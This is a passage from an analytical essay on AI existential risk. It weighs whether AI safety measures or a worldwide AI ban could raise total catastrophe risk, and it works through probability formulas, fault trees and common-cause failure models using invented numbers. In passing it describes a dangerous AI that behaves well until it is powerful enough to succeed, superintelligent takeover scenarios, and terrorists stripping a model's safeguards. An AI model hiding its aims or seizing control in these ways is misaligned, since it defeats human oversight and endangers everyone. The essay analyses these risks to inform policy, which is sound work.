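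This is a serious objection to safety work only if the accident produces a ban that would not otherwise have come. Cappelen and colleagues think the accident would have to be large, clearly caused by AI, and hard to blame on a fault that engineers could correct. In their historical examples, the Hindenburg disaster ended the airship industry, and nuclear accidents made reactors much harder to build. But air pollution kills roughly 7 million people a year and cars kill over a million, and neither has led to a general ban. Sterri and Skjelbred expect that if an AI system killed a small number of people, the companies profiting from AI might present the deaths as the result of a glitch they could fix.

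Cappelen and colleagues also say that near-accidents might be enough to bring about a ban, which weakens their scenario. If an AI system fails to destroy a city only because one safety technology stopped it, that is a near-accident. For the scenario to hold, people would have to ignore the near-accident but respond to the destruction of a city with a worldwide ban. Using the technology and requiring the operators to publish what it stopped might save the city and keep much of the pressure for a ban, which would be a risk-superior move.

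There may also be no small accidents to prevent. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that a dangerous AI might behave well until it is powerful enough to succeed. In that case, safety work would not suppress any useful warnings. Vredenburgh raises a similar problem in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* about slow catastrophes, in which AI gradually makes institutions fragile. Before the financial crisis, banks that ran short of cash could borrow from one another, so early failures did not lead to stricter regulation. A society weakened by AI might likewise absorb every shock until it was too late.

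The last two premises concern what happens after 2030. One is that the ban lasts, but Cappelen and colleagues admit that none of their examples has restrained a technology for close to a thousand years. The other is that the safety technology of 2030 is of no use in 2040, but Sterri and Skjelbred note that preventing minor accidents can teach researchers how to prevent catastrophic ones.

Each doubtful premise shrinks the effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a safety measure there is a 50 per cent chance of a suitable accident, that the accident would raise the chance of a lasting ban by 10 percentage points, and that the ban would lower the chance of catastrophe by 30 points. Preventing the accident then adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 30, or 1.5 points, to the chance of catastrophe. A measure that directly removed 2 points would still be worth having. This calculation leaves out the deaths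 of people in the city, which would not be a catastrophe in the sense used here but should weigh heavily in any decision.

Cappelen and colleagues say the downside is difficult to estimate and does not show that anyone should let a particular accident happen. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn any accident that does occur into support for a ban.

Some critics took this to mean letting accidents happen. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of an accident would be using the victims as a mere means. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues deny that they support causing accidents, or allowing them in any morally relevant sense. But the original paper says that people who favour accident leveraging may have reason to prefer holding companies liable after accidents over requiring licences for their products beforehand, partly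 because liability is less likely to prevent the accidents. Whatever the ethics of that preference, a risk comparison has to include the extra accidents, though campaigning after an accident that nobody could have prevented doesn't add any.

### The doomed rock climber

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025), Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne go further, arguing that safety measures can raise expected harm even if no ban is at stake. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her fall now, when she would only break a few bones.

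Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we do not.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not do it.

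It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. The argument applies only to hazards that grow for as long as nothing goes wrong, so it does not cover sterilising surgical instruments. Clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

By the definitions above, chalk opens a route if it turns a survivable failure into a catastrophic one. If it doesn't change whether the failure is catastrophic, it changes the amount of harm but not the probability of catastrophe.

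An optimist could say that failure is not certain because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss three replies. First, every safety mechanism depends on something fallible, such as a programmer or a shutdown switch. Second, near-perfect safety takes much finer control than destruction does. Third, even if AI is used to improve safety, safety and danger would grow unevenly, and a brief lapse could be enough for catastrophe.

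Others would focus on limiting the damage. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne think this faces the same difficulties and may itself postpone failures until AI is more powerful. They make an exception for measures like fixing handles to the cliff, which help the climber go higher but also let her slow her fall.

The third reply is that the first failure is the wrong thing to look at. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village makes the first successful attack worse, yet it is obviously right. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne agree, but respond that nobody can be sure an AI Armageddon is coming regardless, and that a small early disaster might help prevent a larger one. They accept that the overall effect of safety measures in such cases is complicated. They also admit they have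 no decisive answer to someone who thinks a serious first failure would end AI development for good but a mild one would not.

The premise of certain failure matters more than they allow. If failure is not certain, an analyst has to credit safety measures with the failures they prevent altogether. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure cuts the chance of failure from 90 to 60 per cent but raises the harm of a failure from 10 units to 14. Expected harm falls from 9 units to 8.4. If failure were certain with or without the measure, expected harm would rise from 10 units to 14. Small risks add up over thousands of years, but this gives much less reason to expect failure within a few decades.

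The third premise also fails for some measures. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety*, a commenter objected that the climber example is a poor fit for a pause, the main measure people are arguing for. A pause gives people more time without letting AI become more powerful, so it is more like asking the climber to stop than handing her chalk. The argument works best against measures that speed up AI development by making AI more useful or more trusted. Sterri and Skjelbred think that training AI systems on human feedback, which makes them more reliable for customers, has arguably been one of these measures.

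### Three hard cases

An enforced ban probably opens a route to permanent authoritarian rule, but how much it adds to that risk depends on how the ban is enforced. thedavidsj, who says he played a leading role in advising the US government on export controls for AI chips, argues that chips are much harder to control safely than uranium. Inspectors can monitor uranium, which has two main uses, without monitoring everyone who uses electricity, but chips have countless legitimate uses, so strict control means intruding on the people who use them. He spent months looking for a technical way to detect only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there is probably none. He believes that severe controls would probably add more risk than they remove, but gives no estimate. Cappelen and colleagues are more hopeful about monitoring chips, and think a careful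 ban on the most powerful ones could let safer research continue. Much of the added risk would exist even if the ban failed to stop dangerous AI, because someone could still seize the control system.

AI that reliably obeys whoever controls it blocks most forms of loss of control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that such AI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk. Obedience opens a route to misuse when the plan would otherwise have failed because the AI did not do as it was told. For example, a dictator could replace officials who might disobey with systems that never would. Obedience merely fails to block other routes, since a terrorist might do enough damage with an unreliable system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung maintain that alignment need not, in principle, increase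 misuse. An aligned AI might, for example, refuse to help with mass killing whoever gave the order, but it would then not be obedient in the sense meant here.

A natural limit on capability needs no enforcement, so it opens no route of that kind. But it may not block every route. Vredenburgh argues that AI below the limit could still weaken institutions until they collapse. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if AI could destroy humanity this slowly, the limit would not count as a technical plateau by their definition. This preserves their definition but makes it harder to know whether a plateau has arrived. A mistaken belief in a limit could also open a route if it led companies to relax their precautions.

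All three defeaters also affect risks unrelated to AI going wrong. Cappelen and colleagues note that sophisticated AI may make humanity less likely to die out from other causes. It might, for instance, help researchers stop an engineered pandemic. A ban or a natural limit would take away some of that help, while obedient AI would make it more dependable. Only the help that a defeater removes should count against it, and a ban on stronger systems would still let medical researchers use existing ones. A ban may also have ancillary benefits. Cappelen and colleagues mention that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over the race to build powerful AI, even if neither builds it. A ban that both countries trusted would make that war less likely.

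## Calculating the net change in risk

Once an analyst knows which routes to catastrophe a defeater blocks and which it opens, they have to combine the effects into one number. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each catastrophe, then subtracting the result from 1 to get the overall risk, is easier than adding and subtracting the risks themselves. This method assumes the risks are independent, which is rarely realistic for AI but keeps the steps simple.

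Call the baseline risk P₀. If route *i* has probability pᵢ without the defeater, then by the union formula

P₀ = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

The defeater lowers each pᵢ to some figure rᵢ, which is zero if it blocks the route completely and equal to pᵢ if it has no effect. The residual risk is

R = 1 − ∏(1 − rᵢ).

Let *q* be the probability that the opened route runs to completion, provided no other catastrophe comes first. Humanity has to escape the original routes, which has probability 1 − R, and also the opened route, which has probability 1 − *q*. Total risk with the defeater is therefore

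T = 1 − (1 − R)(1 − *q*),

and the net risk change is T − P₀. If this is negative, the defeater makes catastrophe less likely.

Nobody can measure *q* for something like a permanent surveillance state. But an analyst can calculate how large *q* would have to be to cancel the benefit, much as Newman and colleagues did for families who would drive instead of fly. Setting T equal to P₀ gives (1 − R)(1 − *q**) = 1 − P₀, so the break-even probability is

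*q** = 1 − (1 − P₀)/(1 − R).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five independent routes and each has a 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. The chance that none does is 0.95⁵, or 77.4 per cent, so the baseline risk is 22.6 per cent. A worldwide ban would cut the chance for each route to 1 per cent. The chance that none causes catastrophe would be 0.99⁵, or 95.1 per cent, so the residual risk would be 4.9 per cent.

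If the ban also opens a route to permanent repression with a probability of 10 per cent, the chance of survival is 0.951 × 0.9, or 85.6 per cent, and total risk is 14.4 per cent. The side effect cancels more than half of the ban's benefit, but the ban still lowers total risk by 8.2 points. The break-even probability of repression is 1 − 0.774/0.951, or 18.6 per cent. Anyone who thinks repression is less likely than that should expect the ban to reduce the chance of catastrophe, but may still oppose it if they think some catastrophes are worse than others.

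These figures assume that permanent repression could not happen without the ban. If it could, the baseline should include it as a sixth route. Suppose its probability is 4 per cent without the ban and 10 per cent with it. The baseline risk is then 1 − 0.774 × 0.96, or 25.7 per cent, and the ban lowers it by 11.3 percentage points. Counting repression only in the case with the ban would understate the benefit by about three points.

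Ancillary benefits work the same way. If a ban makes a nuclear war between the United States and China less likely, the war is another route in both products, with a smaller probability in the second. A side effect changes one bracket whether it is helpful or harmful, so the formula doesn't have the lopsidedness that Rascoff and Revesz saw in the older method, although an analyst can still forget to look for helpful side effects.

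### When the attempt may fail

Governments may sign a ban that doesn't hold. Let *h* be the probability that it does. If they start monitoring people as soon as they attempt the ban, repression is possible whether or not the ban works, but the original routes become less likely only if it works. Total risk is then

T = 1 − (1 − *q*)[*h*(1 − R) + (1 − *h*)(1 − P₀)].

The square brackets contain the average chance of escaping the original routes. If the hypothetical ban holds half the time, this is the average of 95.1 and 77.4 per cent, or 86.2 per cent. Multiplying by 0.9 for the opened route gives a 77.6 per cent chance of escaping all the routes, which is a total risk of 22.4 per cent. The risk without the ban was 22.6 per cent, so the remaining benefit is only 0.2 percentage points.

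| Probability of the opened route | Total risk if the ban is certain to hold | Total risk if it holds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9% | 13.8% |
| 5% | 9.7% | 18.1% |
| 10% | 14.4% | 22.4% |
| 15% | 19.2% | 26.7% |
| 20% | 23.9% | 31.0% |

The break-even probability of repression falls from 18.6 to 10.3 per cent, and would be 2.2 per cent if the ban had only a 10 per cent chance of holding. Conversely, if repression has a 10 per cent chance, the ban needs at least a 49 per cent chance of holding to lower total risk.

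The result is quite different if the side effect occurs only when the ban holds, like the loss of AI's help against pandemics. With the same 10 per cent probability, total risk would then be 18.5 per cent, halfway between 14.4 and 22.6 per cent. The break-even probability would stay at 18.6 per cent however likely the ban was to fail, because a failed ban would leave the risk unchanged. Finding out when a side effect begins may therefore be more useful than refining the estimate of its size. If a ban could work at first without its most intrusive powers, governments might also improve it by holding those powers back until enough countries had joined to give it a good chance of holding.

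Failure could also raise the risk from the original routes, as in Grossi's scenario of a failed ban that leaves people with outdated methods of controlling AI. In that case the analyst has to replace P₀ inside the square brackets with a higher number. If a failed ban raised the risk from the original routes to 25 per cent, total risk in the example would be 23.5 per cent, and attempting the ban would do more harm than good.

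### Why the other routes matter

Completely blocking one of the five 5 per cent routes lowers total risk by 4.1 points instead of 5, because another route would have led to catastrophe in some of the same futures. If each of the five routes had a 50 per cent chance, blocking one would lower total risk by only 3.1 points, from 96.9 to 93.8 per cent, even though the blocked route would be ten times as likely.

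Even a gain that small can outweigh a side effect that looks larger. Suppose that blocking the 50 per cent route opens a new one with a 5 per cent chance. The measure still lowers total risk by 2.8 points, and humanity's chance of survival almost doubles, from 3.1 to 5.9 per cent. Subtracting 5 from the 3.1-point gain would wrongly suggest that total risk rises by about two points. The subtraction fails because the other four routes reduce the effect of the new route as well as the gain from blocking the old one.

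Routes that the defeater doesn't affect appear in both 1 − P₀ and 1 − R, so they cancel out of the break-even formula. If a defeater completely blocks one route that has probability *p* and leaves the other original routes unchanged, its break-even probability is *p*. The unaffected routes change the size of the net effect but not whether it is good or bad.

Carlsmith estimated a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. On that figure, a measure that was certain to prevent all such catastrophes, and had no other benefit, would lower total risk only if the other routes to catastrophe it opened had a combined chance below 5 per cent over the same period. He treats the figure as a lower bound, so on his view the threshold would be at least that high.

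The size of the effect still matters to anyone choosing between measures. *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* considers a person deciding which danger to work on. If the person can lower the probability of danger *k* from pₖ to pₖ − dₖ, humanity's chance of surviving all the dangers is multiplied by 1 + dₖ/(1 − pₖ), so the best choice is the danger with the largest dₖ/(1 − pₖ). In the model's example, where AI has a 90 per cent chance of ending the world and biological threats have a 10 per cent chance, lowering the AI risk by one percentage point raises the chance of survival as much as lowering the biological risk by nine.

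Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give another example. If humanity has a 4 per cent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 per cent chance of surviving another, raising the 4 to 9 is better than raising the 40 to 80. The first improvement raises the chance of surviving both to 3.6 per cent, and the second raises it to 3.2 per cent.

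In their first experiment, 783 people in the United States divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent disasters, trying to minimise the chance that any of them would happen. They sensibly favoured risks that were cheap to reduce, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. Elga, presenting the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, highlighted the paper's suggestion that decision makers should see complete packages of measures, each with its estimated reduction in overall risk. For a defeater, that means showing the difference P₀ − T instead of listing benefits and side effects separately.

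How much this matters depends on how large the risks are. *Shortcuts With Chained Probabilities* explains why using two independent chances of the same size *p*, the simplest case. The probability that at least one comes up is 2*p* − *p*². Adding the chances works well for a one-in-a-million risk of death because *p*² is negligible, but it would give a 100% chance of getting tails at least once in two coin tosses, when the actual chance is 75%.

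A commenter on Elga's post made a similar objection to the study, pointing out that in one of its examples humanity's overall chance of survival started below 0.1 per cent. Elga agreed that the effect makes very little difference when every risk is close to zero, and said that the philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point in an appendix to *The Precipice* (2020). For moderate risks, Elga calculated that if humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving one danger and a 99 per cent chance of surviving another, a small improvement in the first chance is worth 10 per cent more than an equal improvement in the second. If the first chance is 80 per cent, improving it is worth about 24 per cent more.

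Ord estimates the total existential risk this century, from natural and man-made causes, at one in six. If the dangers are independent, then for any one danger, the chance of escaping all the others is at least five in six, so removing it lowers the total risk by at least five sixths of its stated probability. Subtracting percentages is therefore a crude but tolerable approximation for someone who accepts Ord's figure, though it can badly mislead someone like Soares, who puts the probability of ruin above 90 per cent.

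### Competing risks and double counting

Demographers have the same problem with causes of death. Cancer and heart disease are competing risks, because a person who dies of one cannot die of the other. If doctors cured cancer, some of the people they saved this decade would die of heart disease before it ended. Total deaths in the decade would therefore fall by less than the number of cancer deaths prevented.

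Everyone dies eventually, so curing a disease postpones death, and it makes sense to count the benefit in years of life. Humanity might avoid every route to AI catastrophe during the period under study, so the change in the total probability of catastrophe is a more natural measure for AI risk.

A route's probability can mean two things, just as a person's chance of dying of cancer can. The chance that someone will die of cancer is lower than the chance that they would die of it if nothing else could kill them first. The union formula for independent routes requires the second kind of probability, but a forecaster who says that misuse has a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity may well mean the first.

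In the invented case of five equal routes at 5 per cent, each would be the first to cause catastrophe in about 4.5 per cent of futures. These figures already allow for overlaps, so adding them gives the correct total of 22.6 per cent. Putting them into the union formula allows for overlaps twice and gives 20.7 per cent. With five routes at 50 per cent, the same mistake gives 65.9 per cent instead of 96.9 per cent.

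Adding risks across categories is wrong when the categories overlap. Our World in Data (2023) explains that the deaths caused by different risk factors do not sum to a meaningful total, because several factors can contribute to one death. The article compares this to an overloaded camel whose back breaks. Removing the hay bale, the other luggage or the rider could have prevented the injury, so counting it once for each would count one injury three times.

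An AI disaster could have several causes. Suppose a terrorist removes a model's safeguards and the model then escapes everyone's control. An analyst who counts this disaster once under misuse and again under loss of control will overestimate the baseline risk and the benefit of a ban that would prevent the disaster. Critics of the ban can also double-count by listing mass surveillance, the end of elections and permanent dictatorship as separate routes to catastrophe that the ban would open, when they are stages of a single route.

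An analyst can also count a measure's benefit twice by starting from a forecast that already assumes the measure. Ord's estimate of one in six assumes that humanity will recognise these dangers and take significant steps against them. He thinks the risk would be about twice as high if people carried on as usual. Ord may therefore have already included some of the benefit of a new treaty, and subtracting it from one in six would count it again. The right baseline is the risk without the treaty, which could be considerably higher than one in six.

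### Conditional figures

Suppose a critic of the ban believes that if someone captured its inspection system, there would be a 50 per cent chance of permanent dictatorship. This figure has to be multiplied by the chance of capture before it is compared with the 17.7 points by which the ban reduces the original risk. If the chance of capture is 20 per cent, the opened route has a probability of 10 per cent, and the ban in the main example is still worthwhile provided it is certain to hold.

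Supporters of a ban could make the opposite mistake with Carlsmith's figures. His probability for the fifth premise, that power-seeking by AI grows until it disempowers humanity, is conditional on the first four premises being true. Comparing it with an overall chance of repression would make the danger from AI look much too large. Carlsmith also mentions a worry that assigning conditional probabilities to the steps of a long argument can introduce biases. For example, if people are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, they will underestimate the probability of a long chain. It would therefore be unfair to divide the opened route into eight steps while estimating the target risk in one.

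A risk estimate can also be conditional on an unstated assumption. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are giving its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. The theory or model may be flawed, or there may be a mistake in the arithmetic. If the chance of such a flaw is far greater than the calculated risk, the estimate is suspect. The paper's test case is the set of risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator.

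The residual risk of 4.9 per cent in the five-route example depends on an argument that the ban would cut every route to 1 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that this argument is wrong and the ban would achieve nothing, the residual risk rises to 0.9 × 4.9 + 0.1 × 22.6, or 6.7 per cent, and the break-even probability falls from 18.6 to 17.1 per cent. This correction is small, but it would be much larger for a defeater whose supporters claimed a residual risk of one in a million. With the same 10 per cent chance of error, the residual risk would be about 2.3 per cent, almost all of it from the possibility that the supporters were wrong.

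### Adding an opened route to a fault tree

So far each route has had a single probability, but a real measure usually acts on particular steps within a route. Barrett and Baum show these steps by combining their fault tree for superintelligence catastrophe with an influence diagram, in which arrows indicate what affects what. Each protective measure is a box, called a decision node because people choose whether to adopt the measure, with arrows to the events whose probability it might change.

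For example, they draw separate arrows from research review boards to each way a project might create a self-improving AI, because the boards may not work equally well against all of them. A board might stop a large project to imitate parts of the human brain, yet miss an AI that emerges from existing networks. Enhancing human abilities has arrows only to the kinds of AI takeoff slow enough for enhanced people to keep up. Encouraging safety research has 30 arrows, because the ways of failing to give an AI safe goals recur throughout that part of the tree.

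To estimate risk from the diagram, an analyst would assign a probability to each event at the bottom and work upwards. At an AND gate, where all the conditions must hold, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones. At an OR gate, where any one event is enough, the analyst can use the union formula for independent events if the events are independent. Adopting a measure changes some of the probabilities at the bottom, and the analyst then recalculates the total.

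In some places Barrett and Baum did not know which gate was right, such as whether an AI needs both safe goals and stable goals from the start or whether one safeguard could make up for the lack of another. They label such gates "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each possibility a probability. The choice of gate can greatly change the estimated risk. If two independent safeguards each have a 20 per cent chance of failing (invented numbers again), the chance of overall failure is 4 per cent if either safeguard is enough but 36 per cent if both have to work.

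Barrett and Baum use the decision nodes to represent ways of reducing risk, but they also describe harmful effects that could be added to the tree. Enhanced humans might keep an AI under control, but they might also create an unsafe one. An analyst could show this with an extra arrow from human enhancement to the creation of self-improving AI. Similarly, a review board that delayed a project could make the AI's goals safer by giving people more time to learn how to make it safe. But the AI might then improve itself faster and be harder to contain, because the available hardware would be more advanced.

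Permanent repression caused by a ban requires a new branch. Everything in the existing tree leads to a takeover by a superintelligence, so placing repression under its AND gates would make repression impossible without a takeover. The analyst should instead add a new top event, catastrophe of either kind, with an OR gate joining takeover and repression. The repression branch could have an AND gate with three conditions: governments build a monitoring system, someone captures it, and nobody can ever remove them. A decision node for attempting a ban would then have one arrow to the creation of self-improving AI and another to the building of the monitoring system, which could happen even if the ban failed.

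Suppose, with invented numbers, that takeover has a 20 per cent chance at the baseline and that attempting a ban halves this. The attempt has a 90 per cent chance of producing a monitoring system, the system has a 20 per cent chance of being captured, and half of all captures are permanent. The attempt therefore creates a 9 per cent chance of permanent capture (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5). The total risk of takeover or permanent capture is 1 − 0.9 × 0.91, or 18.1 per cent, slightly below the 20 per cent baseline.

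Drawing the branch also makes it easier to look for improvements. If rival governments shared control of the monitoring system, and this halved the chance of capture without weakening the ban, total risk would fall to about 14 per cent.

Adding the branch requires a consistent definition of catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume in their model that losing control to a superintelligence is not catastrophic in itself, and count only the further harm it might do. But an analyst might count permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe simply because people lose control of their future. To be consistent, the analyst would also have to count permanent rule by a superintelligence, even a kind one, or explain why it is different. Otherwise the comparison will count a loss of control against the ban but ignore the same loss in the baseline.

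## When routes and side effects share causes

In the five-route example, the ban cuts the chance of each original route from 5 to 1 per cent but adds a 10 per cent chance of permanent repression. If all these risks are independent, total risk falls from 22.6 to 14.4 per cent. But the ban could instead raise total risk, even with the same individual probabilities, depending on which disasters tend to happen in the same futures.

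Shared causes matter in three cases. The original routes may share causes with each other, as when careless companies make both misuse and loss of control more likely. The opened routes may also share causes, since someone who takes over an inspection system could use it for several terrible purposes. And an original route may share a cause with an opened one. For example, a government too incompetent to control AI may also be too incompetent to keep its inspectors honest.

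### How far the total can move

However the routes overlap, the chance that at least one of them runs to completion cannot be lower than the probability of the likeliest route. It also cannot be higher than the sum of all the probabilities, or 100 per cent if the sum is larger than that. In symbols,

max(pᵢ) ≤ P ≤ min(1, ∑pᵢ).

Five routes at 5 per cent can therefore give a baseline anywhere from 5 to 25 per cent. The baseline is 5 per cent if all five routes succeed in the same futures. Suppose the ban closes all five in four-fifths of those futures and none in the rest. The residual risk is then 1 per cent, and the break-even probability is 1 − 0.95/0.99, or 4.0 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of repression, independent of everything else, brings total risk to 10.9 per cent. The ban therefore raises total risk by 5.9 points, whereas it lowered total risk by 8.2 points when the routes were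 independent.

The ban can do even worse. Suppose that in each doomed future it closes four of the five routes, and that each route is equally often the one it misses. Every route's probability still falls from 5 to 1 per cent, but every doomed future stays doomed, so any independent side effect makes the ban harmful. At the other extreme, if no two routes ever succeed in the same future, the break-even probability is 21.1 per cent. The individual probabilities alone are therefore compatible with a break-even probability anywhere from zero to 21.1 per cent.

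### A good world and a bad one

A model in which one unknown fact affects every route is more realistic than one in which the routes always coincide or never do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that we live in a bad world, where AI is hard to control and governments handle it poorly. In the bad world each route independently has a 41 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, and in the good world a 1 per cent chance. Each route still averages 5 per cent, because 0.1 × 41 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.

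The chance of at least one catastrophe is 92.9 per cent in the bad world and 4.9 per cent in the good one, so the baseline risk is 0.1 × 92.9 + 0.9 × 4.9, or 13.7 per cent. If the ban cuts every route by 80 per cent in both worlds, the residual risk is 34.8 per cent in the bad world and 1.0 per cent in the good one, or 4.4 per cent overall. The break-even probability is 9.7 per cent, about half what it was when the routes were independent.

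If the chance of repression is 10 per cent in both worlds, it is just above break-even, and the ban raises total risk slightly, to 13.9 per cent. But repression may be more likely in one world than in the other. If it happens only in the bad world, it has to be certain there to average 10 per cent overall. Total risk is then 10.9 per cent, and the ban is worthwhile. Even certain repression does little harm in the bad world, because humanity would have had only a 7.1 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe there without the ban. If repression happens only in the good world, its chance there has to be 11.1 per cent to give the same average. Total risk is then 14.3 per cent, and the ban does more harm than good.

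Every row of this table uses the same individual probabilities: 5 per cent for each route without the ban, 1 per cent with it, and 10 per cent for repression.

| How the risks overlap | Baseline risk | Total risk with the ban | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 22.6% | 14.4% | −8.2 |
| Original routes always coincide, repression independent | 5.0% | 10.9% | +5.9 |
| Two worlds, repression equally likely in both | 13.7% | 13.9% | +0.2 |
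| Two worlds, repression only in the bad one | 13.7% | 10.9% | −2.8 |
| Two worlds, repression only in the good one | 13.7% | 14.3% | +0.6 |

Whether a side effect belongs in the good world or the bad one depends on how it comes about. Repression by incompetent or hostile governments probably belongs mostly in the bad world. The loss of AI's help against pandemics belongs mostly in the good world, because people in the bad world would probably not have survived long enough to benefit from that help.

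The model's assumption that the ban works equally well in both worlds favours the ban, because the governments that would handle AI badly are also the ones most likely to cheat on a treaty. If the ban worked only in the good world, each route would still average 4.3 per cent, but the residual risk would be 10.2 per cent and the break-even probability only 3.9 per cent.

### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers routinely deal with shared causes. They call it a common-cause failure when a single flood, power cut or careless maintenance crew disables both of a power station's backup pumps. The textbook *Risk Assessment* calls the dependence between two components positive if the failure of one makes the other more likely to fail.

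The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, which, according to *Risk Assessment*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 uses for this purpose. The model divides each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that disable every component at once. The shared fraction is β. If each of two pumps has a probability *Q* of failing, the chance that both fail is approximately

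β*Q* + [(1 − β)*Q*]².

Suppose two pumps each fail 1 per cent of the time (an invented figure). If their failures have no shared causes, both fail together once in 10,000 times. If a tenth of each pump's failures have a shared cause, both fail together about 11 times in 10,000, nearly always because of the shared cause.

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always disables every component. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants mostly use two more detailed approaches, the alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models. These have extra parameters for causes that disable only some components. Engineers can estimate such parameters from plants' operating records, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes.

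In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) apply the idea to AI safeguards. If ten safeguards each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10 per cent if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many weaknesses. For example, developers may be unwilling to make sacrifices for safety, such as accepting a less capable system, or AI's abilities may jump suddenly. The comparison is theoretical, so it can't show how often the techniques would fail together in practice.

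Correlation can increase or decrease risk. If ten redundant safeguards must all fail before disaster follows, correlation between their failures makes disaster more likely. But when any one of ten routes is enough to cause catastrophe, correlation between the routes makes catastrophe less likely.

The same logic applies to the routes that a ban opens. Suppose a single international body enforces the ban, and whoever captured it could impose permanent repression, use rivals' military secrets to launch a nuclear war, or release pathogen designs that inspectors had seized. Give each of these a 5 per cent chance (also invented), and let β be the share of that chance that comes from capture of the body. If capture always leads to all three, the chance of at least one is about

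1 − (1 − 0.05β)[1 − 0.05(1 − β)]³.

If capture plays no part, so that the three routes have entirely separate causes, the result is 14.3 per cent. It falls to 9.6 per cent if half of each route's probability comes from capture, 6.9 per cent if four-fifths does, and 5 per cent if all of it does. The break-even probability in the two-world model was 9.7 per cent, so on these figures the ban would lower total risk only if capture accounted for about half or more of the danger from each opened route. This assumes that each route's danger is the same in both worlds.

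Dividing the body into three agencies could therefore increase the risk. If each agency controlled one of the dangerous powers and was as easy to capture as the single body, there would be three chances of capture instead of one. The division would help only if it made capture harder. Reducing the chance of capture is also an efficient way to lower the combined risk when capture is the main shared cause. With β at four-fifths, halving that chance lowers the combined risk from 6.9 to 4.9 per cent.

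Anyone who captured the ban's inspectors could also exempt themselves and build the AI the ban was supposed to prevent. This danger is part of the residual risk, so an analyst who assumes the ban would still work after capture will underestimate that risk.

### Harms that accumulate

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a slow collapse in which each harm is survivable on its own. This collapse does not fit a list of separate routes, where each route is assumed to be enough to cause a catastrophe. Her example, set in 2040, is the "perfect storm MISTER", named after the initials of its ingredients: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

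By then, fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and hackers can break in through household appliances. A cyberattack using AI then cuts off power on three continents. Unstable financial markets collapse, and people who no longer trust one another riot and resist efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

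An analyst making a disjunctive estimate would ask how likely each of these harms is to destroy civilisation by itself. The analyst might reasonably answer zero for each one, and the union formula would then give a total of zero.

Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that each of the five harms has a 30 per cent chance of becoming severe and that civilisation collapses if at least four of them do. If the harms are independent, the chance of collapse is 3.1 per cent. Now suppose that reckless use of AI makes each harm 50 per cent likely in half of all futures, and that each is 10 per cent likely in the other half. The average for each harm is still 30 per cent, but the chance of collapse triples to 9.4 per cent. Correlation raises the risk here because several things have to go wrong together, as with the pumps.

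This makes opened routes harder to find. A ban's inspectors, for example, would add to the surveillance. If the ban raised the chance of severe surveillance from 30 to 60 per cent and changed nothing else, the chance of collapse in the independent case would rise from 3.1 to 5.3 per cent. An analyst who asked only whether surveillance could cause a catastrophe by itself would miss this increase. The ban might also slow automation or reduce manipulation, which would lower the chance of collapse in the same calculation.

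Feedback between harms is harder to calculate than a shared cause. Kasirzadeh describes a cycle in which governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. An ordinary fault tree runs upwards from causes to effects, so it has no obvious place for such a loop. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces six catastrophic risks step by step but separates linear from non-linear ones. Chin treats an attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon as linear. For risks that involve feedback or cascading failures, Chin recommends methods designed for complex systems over traditional risk management.

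Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment with no probability attached, and she acknowledges that accumulating risks are harder to quantify than single decisive events. She also considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread around the world quickly, but much weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since most of what it disrupted recovered within a few years.

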